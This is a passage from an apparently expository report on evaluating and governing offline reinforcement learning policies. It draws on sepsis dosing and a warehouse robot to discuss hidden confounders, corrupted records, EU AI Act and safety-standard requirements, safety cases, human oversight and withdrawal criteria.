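| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

Every row is consistent with the same records. A randomised trial couldn't show which row is correct either, because each patient would still receive only one treatment. Li, Wu and Shi recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range of ρ.

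Their method first estimates the harm rate for each recorded decision and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome, where β is a weight the designer chooses. It then runs ordinary value learning on the adjusted outcomes. Thomas and colleagues oppose putting harm back into the reward, although for any β, some explicit limit on the harm rate leads to the same policy.

The main test used 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with monthly measurements over 60 months and four possible treatments. These are the estimates for ρ = 0:

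| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Learned with β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

With β = 7, the harm rate fell by three-quarters and the outcome by 16 per cent. The estimates reweight each recorded month separately, so they score a new policy on patients whose condition still reflects the old treatment. The definition also never counts the reference action as harmful. If medication is the reference, a patient who dies for lack of surgery doesn't count as harmed.

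The method also assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Li, Wu and Shi acknowledge that nobody can verify this from the data.

### Hidden causes

Doctors and drivers act on information that the record omits. Suppose 1,000 patients could receive a drug, and half of them are severely ill. Doctors can see at the bedside which patients are severely ill, but the record doesn't show it.

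| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 of 400 died (40%) | 50 of 100 died (50%) |
| Less ill | 8 of 100 died (8%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
| All patients, as the record shows them | 168 of 500 died (34%) | 90 of 500 died (18%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups. But because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients, it appears to almost double mortality in the records. A learner would withhold the drug from everyone and predict that 18 per cent would die. Actual mortality would be 30 per cent, compared with 26 per cent under the doctors' decisions and 24 per cent if everyone received the drug.

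None of the safeguards described earlier would catch this. Pessimism doesn't discourage withholding the drug, because the drug was withheld in half the records. A statistical test would predict the same 18 per cent, and more records would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. A shield that takes its probabilities from the log would block giving the drug before it blocked withholding it.

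Unrecorded causes can also make a dangerous action look safe. A driver might edge across a junction only after making eye contact with another driver. If the log contains positions and speeds but not eye contact, edging across looks safe in general, and a learned agent may do it in front of someone who hasn't seen the car.

The warehouse operator can measure harm more reliably if a software controller produced the log. When the log contains everything the controller used to choose its actions, nothing hidden can have influenced those choices. The same can't be assumed of hospital records or human driving logs, because people may have acted on information that wasn't recorded.

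### The sepsis case

Researchers have debated hidden causes most fully in work on sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* explains that doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Doctors must decide repeatedly how much of each to give and when, and they see the outcome only later, so the problem suits reinforcement learning.

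In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system on intensive care records to recommend these doses. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the system analysed the records of 96,000 US patients, and its decisions matched or improved on the doctors' 98 per cent of the time. That comparison was made using the records, without treating patients with the system.

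Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest when the doctors' actual doses matched the system's recommendations. But a useless policy can pass this check. In the table above, a system that always recommends withholding the drug matches the doctors for 500 patients. Of these, 18 per cent died, compared with 34 per cent of the others, because the doctors tended to withhold the drug from patients who were less ill to begin with.

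Later studies have used the same comparison. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found lower mortality when doses were similar to its policy's, and took this as a sign that following the policy could improve survival. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that, in data from nearly 11,000 patients, mortality was lower where care had matched a system's advice. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* warns, however, that a match may only be a sign that the patient was better managed in other ways.

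Importance sampling can fail in a similar way. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* considers an agent that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so the records of those who died despite treatment get a weight near zero. Most of the deaths drop out of the estimate, so the policy looks excellent. When doctors do withhold treatment, it is usually because the family has decided to stop, which a dosing record may not show.

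Jeter, Josef and colleagues challenged the 2018 result by examining the treatments that the system recommended for individual patients (*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019). This check is useful because a doctor can recognise an implausible dose that an average conceals. Komorowski and colleagues responded with further details of their method (*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019). Three of them had earlier co-written *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* with Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), so the system's developers already knew that evaluation was difficult.

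A simulator lets researchers compare an estimate with what actually happens. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes such an experiment by Oberst and Sontag. They trained a policy on simulated sepsis records and evaluated it from those records, using both importance sampling and a learned model. The estimates were optimistic, and the policy did badly when they ran it in the simulator.

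The choice of evaluation method can also change which policy ranks best. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results varied greatly with the evaluation measure and the setup of the decision problem, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) reports that the interval between decisions also affects the results.

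Papers still claim to beat doctors on such estimates. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, compared their policy with past treatment in three ways:

| Evaluation method | Learned policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| Value learning | 18.42 | 17.76 |
| Doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

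The learned policy scores 0.3 to 0.7 higher than the doctors in each row. But the methods' estimates of the value of what the doctors did differ by about 9, so unless the methods use different scales, the uncertainty is much larger than the improvement. Purwanti and colleagues present the results as a reason for further validation. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* also found that estimates varied widely, with confidence intervals that overlapped between methods.

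### Keeping the whole course of treatment near the data

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, this one in conservative Q-learning. The method discourages unrecorded actions, but a series of recorded actions can still lead to a state unlike any in the records. For example, each high dose may appear in the records even though no patient ever received ten in a row.

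The method trains a "guardian" to recognise combinations of patient state and treatment that lie outside the data. It then learns a model of how patients respond and looks for the best policy in that model, while limiting how often the patient leaves the region covered by the data. The policy should also keep the patient's oxygen saturation at or above 92 per cent and urine output at or above 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

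The test used 18,923 intensive care stays. Policies trained without the guardian often led to states outside the data, while those trained with it mostly stayed within the data. The full method had an estimated mortality of 1.4 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for the doctors, a reduction of 78 per cent.

Both mortality figures are estimates, and there is reason to doubt them. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised its agreement with doctors from 79 to 91 per cent, but raised its estimated mortality from 4.9 to 5.5 per cent. We can't tell from these estimates whether the guardian made the policy worse or removed an error that had made it look too good.

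The theory has a gap too. It is meant to guarantee that the learned region lies within the true one, but with a tolerance of 0.01 and a 5 per cent risk of error, the printed formula requires only 13 records, while the standard inequality it resembles would require about 15,000. The experiments also used a simpler guardian than the one in the proof.

Even a perfect guardian would not remove hidden causes. In the drug example, both treating and withholding are well inside the recorded region.

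### Missing, mistaken and tampered records

Deleting a few records from a log can hide rare harm. Suppose the old robot had 20 collisions in 10,000 crossings. Deleting those 20 records removes only 0.2 per cent of the log, but the remaining records show no collisions and give an upper bound on the collision rate of about 3 per 10,000, when the true rate is 20.

Collisions can go unreported without anyone acting dishonestly. If staff report only half of all collisions and the log shows none in 10,000 crossings, the upper bound on the true rate is 6 per 10,000 instead of 3. The operator can make this correction only by finding out how many collisions go unreported. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) addresses the general problem of outcomes that are missing for reasons related to the outcomes themselves.

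The recorded action may also be wrong. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) points out that late charting, mistakes or administrative coding can make hospital records differ from the treatment a patient received. If a nurse gives a drug at 2 o'clock and enters it at 4, after the patient's blood pressure has recovered, the record shows the recovery before the drug that caused it.

Deliberate tampering is harder to correct, because the attacker can choose the most damaging records. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn from comparisons. Each record contains two runs and labels showing which run each agent prefers. An attacker who has seen the whole dataset may change any fraction ε of it, up to half.

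The method first estimates the agents' rewards while limiting the influence of records that fit badly. It then looks for a joint policy under which no agent could gain much by changing its own policy. If the data cover everything that could matter, the gain still available to an agent grows almost in proportion to ε, the share of false records. If they cover only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it, which is the condition of Cui and Du, the gain grows with √ε. An operator with the narrower data has to cut the share of false records by three-quarters to halve this part of the error.

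These bounds are far from a usable safety margin. The bound for full coverage includes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the game and exceeds 22,000 for ten moves. The user also has to supply ε, which an attacker is unlikely to disclose. Nika and colleagues ran no experiments. Only the last of their three algorithms is computationally practical, because it computes a weaker kind of equilibrium.

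Robust methods may create a further safety problem by removing evidence of harm. The record of a real accident can look like a false record, since both are rare and fit poorly with the rest of the data. An operator who automatically discards outliers could therefore remove real accidents along with the errors.

### Harms that nobody listed

Someone has to define harm before it can be measured. In the Seldonian framework the user defines it, but in practice a researcher often does, and has to choose from the variables already in the database. Yan and colleagues set limits on oxygen and urine output. Their policy has no separate limit on fluid, though *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* notes that too much fluid can also injure organs. Their records cover at most 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, so an injury that appears a month later can't count against a treatment.

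In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) derive the learning objective from written clinical notes. They observe that the outcomes that matter are hard to specify and that structured data often miss aspects of a patient's course, such as the response to treatment. The notes can capture something that a nurse thought worth writing down, but not a harm that the staff overlooked or that the patient never mentioned.

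In the warehouse, the log comes from the operator's own sensors. If the robot forces a forklift to brake and the forklift's load falls after the robot has left, the log may show a normal delivery. The log also doesn't record that some staff walk further to avoid the robots or find them frightening. The people harmed in these ways usually don't choose the constraint function.

A policy can pass a test for collisions at any confidence level and still make falls more common. Asking the staff, patients or pedestrians affected may reveal other harms to test for, but the existing log may contain no measurements of them, in which case the operator would have to collect new data.

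### In defence of the records

Defenders of evaluation from records can point out that current practice also does harm. Komorowski and colleagues cite evidence that doctors' present use of fluids and vasopressors is suboptimal and probably harms some patients. Medicine also already relies partly on observational data. Sepsis guidelines, for example, draw on observational studies as well as randomised trials.

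Researchers can reduce the role of chance. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* tested whether a 95 per cent lower bound on the learned policy's reward exceeded the doctors' average. This test is much stricter than comparing two estimates, but it doesn't account for hidden causes.

Better records can make some hidden causes visible. *MORE-CLEAR* (2025) uses language models to add information from clinical notes to the patient's recorded state, and reports higher estimated survival on three datasets. If doctors wrote down the signs that made them treat one patient more aggressively than another, the learner can take those signs into account. But the survival figures still come from the records, so we can't tell from them how much influence the remaining hidden causes have.

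Another approach, used in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is to treat other observations as stand-ins for the hidden state. In one of the paper's tests, a sepsis simulator omits whether a patient is diabetic in 25 per cent of cases. The method requires stand-ins with the right relationship to the hidden state, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than to confirm in a hospital.

An analyst can also calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the apparent harm. In the drug example, treated patients died 1.87 times as often as the others. A hidden cause could explain all of that difference only if it were at least 1.87 times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of death by at least 1.87. Severe illness easily meets both conditions. If doctors could rule out a cause that strong, the apparent harm would be more credible. The calculation is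 harder over a long course of treatment, since hidden causes can influence every decision.

The most modest defence of using records is that they can help researchers choose which policies to test in practice. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, calls for prospective evaluation before anyone deploys such systems. Independent checks have found serious faults in simpler tools. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a widely used sepsis alarm detected only 33 per cent of cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

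Prospective data don't remove hidden causes by themselves. The same review describes a study of another alarm that covered over 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. But clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so the patients whose alerts were acted on in that time may have differed from the others from the start. Random assignment would address this problem, though a trial would still need enough patients to detect rare harms.

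The AI Clinician's developers began with a more limited test. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for an observational study in four intensive care units to confirm that the software works reliably. A passive test can reveal missing data and strange recommendations without exposing patients to the system's advice, but it can't show what would happen if doctors followed that advice. The registry entry for a further observational study, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists a planned enrollment of 64 participants. The entry was last updated in February 2023, and the study's status is unknown.

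## What laws and safety standards require

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has no special rules for offline reinforcement learning. Its requirements depend on what a system does, so they are the same for a policy learned from old logs as for one learned in a simulator. The closest match is a code for "AI systems that learn from their environment", in a list for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added this code to the Act in July 2026. The code fits an online learner better than an offline one, which finishes learning before it acts.

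### Which systems are high-risk

Most of the Act's safety requirements apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if EU law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Both conditions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law.

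AI that only improves performance or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The warehouse robot's policy is meant to deliver packages faster, but a bad policy steering a heavy robot among staff could hurt someone. The manufacturer might argue that a bad policy would only waste time, because a separate controller enforces the separation distance whatever the policy does. It is unclear whether such a safeguard would take the policy out of the high-risk class.

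The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, so as of December 2026 no provider has to meet them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed, even if technical standards arrive late.

A system already on the market by the date that applies to it stays exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and the exemption also covers new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is unclear whether retraining an unchanged network on new logs counts as a significant design change. If it does, a manufacturer has a reason to keep selling a policy trained on old records, even if people's behaviour has changed since.

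Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to vehicles, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows. The other requirements apply through each sector's own laws. For example, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aircraft.

Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that a dispute over whether the Act should cover regulated products nearly derailed the negotiations. The European Parliament wanted to take all of these products out of the Act, arguing that sector laws already covered them and that a second set of rules would duplicate work. The final text removed only machinery from the Act's direct coverage, so medical devices remain directly under the Act.

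### Risk, data and robustness

The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the risk management duties of the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. Before sale, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A constraint function with a required level and a δ of 0.05 would fit that description well. But the article sets no failure rate and requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", so the provider must choose and justify its own rate.

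The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, which under the European Commission's *Article 3* can result from human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems. Suppose staff learn that the robot always yields and begin to step out in front of it. This may not be misuse in the legal sense, because they are not using the robot. It is still a risk of ordinary use, and a provider would struggle to call it unforeseeable after researchers have described it.

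The most demanding duties for an offline learner concern data. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the "behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will work. A log from the operator's own warehouse covers the right building and the right people, but it shows those people responding to the old policy. The provider must identify data gaps that prevent compliance and state its assumptions about what the data represent. Those assumptions should include stationarity and any reason for thinking that the log contains the responses that matter.

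For robustness, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". This covers an agent among unfamiliar partners, but the article again gives no figure. It also has a clause on feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort its own later inputs. That clause applies only to systems that continue to learn after release, so it does not cover a fixed policy, even if drivers or staff change their behaviour in response. It is debatable whether the clause covers an operator who retrains the policy offline every few months. The data article applies more broadly, requiring every provider to check the data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

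*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions and possible difficulties in applying them. Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail, but their delay was one reason the requirements were postponed.

### Road vehicles

An automated car can cause a crash even when all its parts work as designed, for instance if its policy wrongly predicts that another driver will yield. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers such hazards, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor. Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then look for evidence that few hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered. For example, another driver may respond in a way that does not appear in the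 logged training data. The standard sets no common limit on failure rates, so each manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in vehicles, including how to specify and check datasets and how to argue that the AI is safe enough. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case and continued measurement after release, but it sets no pass/fail threshold for safety.

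UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has more numbers. When a slower car cuts in ahead, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to impact is more than

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

provided that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The regulation thus fixes how badly another driver may behave before a crash stops counting against the automated car. An offline developer can check whether the log contains cut-ins near that threshold. If it contains none, the developer needs a simulator or a test track.

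The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closest to setting a failure rate. They give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show this from driving alone, which would take 1,000 cars running day and night more than three years. Manufacturers therefore have to combine driving data with simulation, track tests and an argument that connects them.

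### Industrial robots near people

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces around them. ISO 3691-4, a related standard for driverless trucks, covers warehouse vehicles without an arm. Both rely on explicit limits, such as protective stops and reduced speed near people, and the manufacturer shows by calculation and measurement that each limit works.

These standards set failure rates only for the safety controls. Many safety functions must reach "performance level d", which allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. That figure covers a protective stop failing when someone needs it, but not how often a learned policy drives the robot towards a person or whether the designer chose the right distance. A robot with a poor policy can meet the standard, as long as the protective stop halts the robot when the policy makes a mistake.

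The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older machine safety directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent assessment of machines that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. Lawyers could dispute whether a policy that stops learning before sale is self-evolving. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission must also add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

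Those requirements will apply only to AI that meets both conditions for high-risk status, one of which is independent assessment. A manufacturer that puts every safety function in a conventional controller may avoid the assessment, and the AI requirements may then not apply to the learned policy. This gives manufacturers a legal reason to favour explicit limits, which is probably a sound incentive for preventing collisions. But a conventional stop does not prevent a robot from blocking an aisle and forcing staff to walk into forklift traffic.

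### Medical devices

In the EU, a dosing system that counts as a medical device and needs independent assessment will have to meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028. The Commission may limit requirements that medical device law already covers at least as strictly. A hospital that substantially modifies a purchased system, perhaps by retraining it on its own patients, can take on the provider's duties. The Act therefore requires the original provider to share the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly ruled out converting the system into a high-risk one.

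The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve retraining in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* that describes each future change, the method for making and testing it, and its benefits and risks. A manufacturer could, for example, plan to retrain a dosing policy every six months and release the new version only if it passed tests that the FDA had already reviewed. The guidance does not set a failure rate, and its recommendations are not binding.

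Such a plan resembles a Seldonian algorithm, because a policy that fails the test never reaches patients. But the test can be unreliable, because the records from those six months come from doctors who had seen the system's advice. If they followed it for routine patients and overruled it for the sickest, the records contain a hidden cause that the system helped to create. A plan that tests retrained policies only on such records could approve a worse policy each time. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by recording why doctors overruled the advice, or by withholding it for a random sample of decisions where doctors consider either course safe.

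### A safety case for the warehouse robot

Since most of these rules leave the failure rate open, the operator needs a way to justify one. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. For the warehouse robot, the main claim could be:

*In this building, at up to 2 metres per second, among trained staff and the two other makes of robot now on site, the robot hits a person less than once in 10,000 crossings, with 95 per cent confidence.*

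Each view of reliability can contribute evidence.

| View | Evidence for the claim | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the data | The policy's actions are common in the log, and the old controller's collision rate is known | The log may contain bad habits, and a partner's unexpected move can put the robot in an unfamiliar state |
| Test before use | A bound on close passes, from episodes kept out of training | The bound assumes that partners behave as recorded, and the log contains few collisions |
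| Explicit limits | Measured braking distances, and a separate controller that enforces the separation distance | Someone may step out from behind a shelf inside that distance |
| Interaction | Trials with staff and with the other makes of robot | The trials involve few people, low speeds and a short time |

The explicit limits should be the main support for this claim, because the operator can check them without knowing how the policy will behave. The statistical test is weaker evidence than its precise figures suggest, because it estimates collisions from close passes using a ratio that the new policy may change.

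Four pieces of evidence do not necessarily make the case four times as strong, because the failures they cover can share a cause. Suppose the policy drives dangerously close to someone once in 100 crossings, and the safety controller fails to stop the robot in one of every 1,000 such approaches. If the two failures are independent, the robot hits someone once in 100,000 crossings, well within the limit of one in 10,000. But if a dirty sensor causes a tenth of the dangerous approaches and also keeps the controller from detecting the person, the robot hits someone about once in 1,000 crossings, ten times the limit. The case therefore needs evidence that the policy and the controller don't depend on the same sensor.

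A safety case can also fail because the people preparing it already believe the system is safe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because of its record. People may make the same assumption when a log shows few collisions. An independent assessor can help by looking for responses or kinds of harm that are missing from the log.

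### Shadow operation and limited release

The gaps in the table mostly concern what happens once the robot moves among people, so the operator has to close them in stages. In *shadow operation*, the learned policy receives live sensor data and records what it would do, while the old controller drives. This can reveal missing inputs, unfamiliar states and strange choices at no risk to staff, much like the passive test of the AI Clinician. But once the two disagree, everything that follows results from the old controller's action, so shadow operation tests single decisions and can't show how anyone would respond to the new policy.

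The next stage is a limited release, perhaps one robot in one aisle at 0.5 metres per second. To support the main claim directly, the operator needs 30,000 crossings without hitting anyone. At 50 crossings an hour for 16 hours a day, one robot would need about 38 days. Low-speed crossings provide little evidence about collisions at 2 metres per second, so the operator would have to repeat the count at 1 and 2 metres per second, bringing the total to nearly four months.

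Ten robots would finish each step in under four days, but that may be too fast, because extra robots produce collision data faster without making staff adjust any sooner. The operator should therefore set a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of crossings.

EU law allows such stages. The AI Act exempts research and testing before sale, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a trial among staff is subject to legal rules that don't apply to training in a simulator. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

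### Can a person intervene in time?

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system, override its output and halt it in a safe state, for instance with a stop button. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not specify how quickly they must react.

A supervisor is often too slow to prevent a collision. Suppose a person steps out 4 metres ahead of a robot travelling at 2 metres per second and stands still. An automatic system that reacts in half a second stops the robot after 2 metres. If a remote supervisor takes 2 seconds to notice and press a stop button, and the signal takes another 0.3 seconds, the robot would cover 4.6 metres before starting to brake, so it hits the person at full speed.

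Supervisors also get little practice at stepping in, and they get less as the policy improves. Twenty robots that each make 50 crossings an hour make 1,000 crossings an hour in total. If one crossing in 10,000 needs a human to step in, the supervisor will see such a case about once every ten hours, or less than once per eight-hour shift.

UN Regulation No. 157 allows for drivers who are slow to take over from an automated lane-keeping system. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. The driver is therefore a backup for problems the system can predict, such as the end of a motorway, but is little help when another car swerves.

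A doctor usually has only minutes to consider a dosing recommendation, so the main difficulty is recognising a bad one. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people regard human oversight as a panacea, although humans do not always judge AI decisions well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what overseers must be able to do, including interpreting outputs correctly and deciding when not to use them. A hospital could test these abilities by giving doctors simulated cases with some deliberately bad recommendations. If the doctors caught 18 of 20 bad recommendations, the result would still be consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 72 per cent.

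People are more useful for problems that build up over days. A supervisor who notices that staff have started walking in front of the robots can lower the speed limit or close an aisle before anyone gets hurt. To do this, the supervisor needs the authority to slow deliveries without first proving that the robots are dangerous.

### When to withdraw the policy

The operator should write down the conditions for withdrawal before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. For the warehouse robot, they could include:

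- any injury, or any collision that the safety controller should have prevented
- more people stepping out in front of the robot than the statistical test assumed, as counted by the monitoring for changes in partners' behaviour
- a new make of robot on the floor, new shelving or a changed sensor, since the main claim covers only the present site
- a rise in the share of states that are unlike anything in the log.

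Withdrawal also requires a safe fallback. In a warehouse, that can be a low speed limit or a full stop. In a hospital, staff must be ready to take over dosing at once and must have kept up the skill to do so.

The rules for restarting the test matter just as much. Suppose the robot's true rate is one collision in 10,000 crossings, so it should fail. It still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 crossings without a collision. If the operator resets the count after every collision and retests the same policy, the chance of at least one collision-free run in ten attempts is about 40 per cent. Collisions should therefore stay in the count until the policy or the safety controller has changed, and the changed system must then complete 30,000 crossings of its own without a collision.
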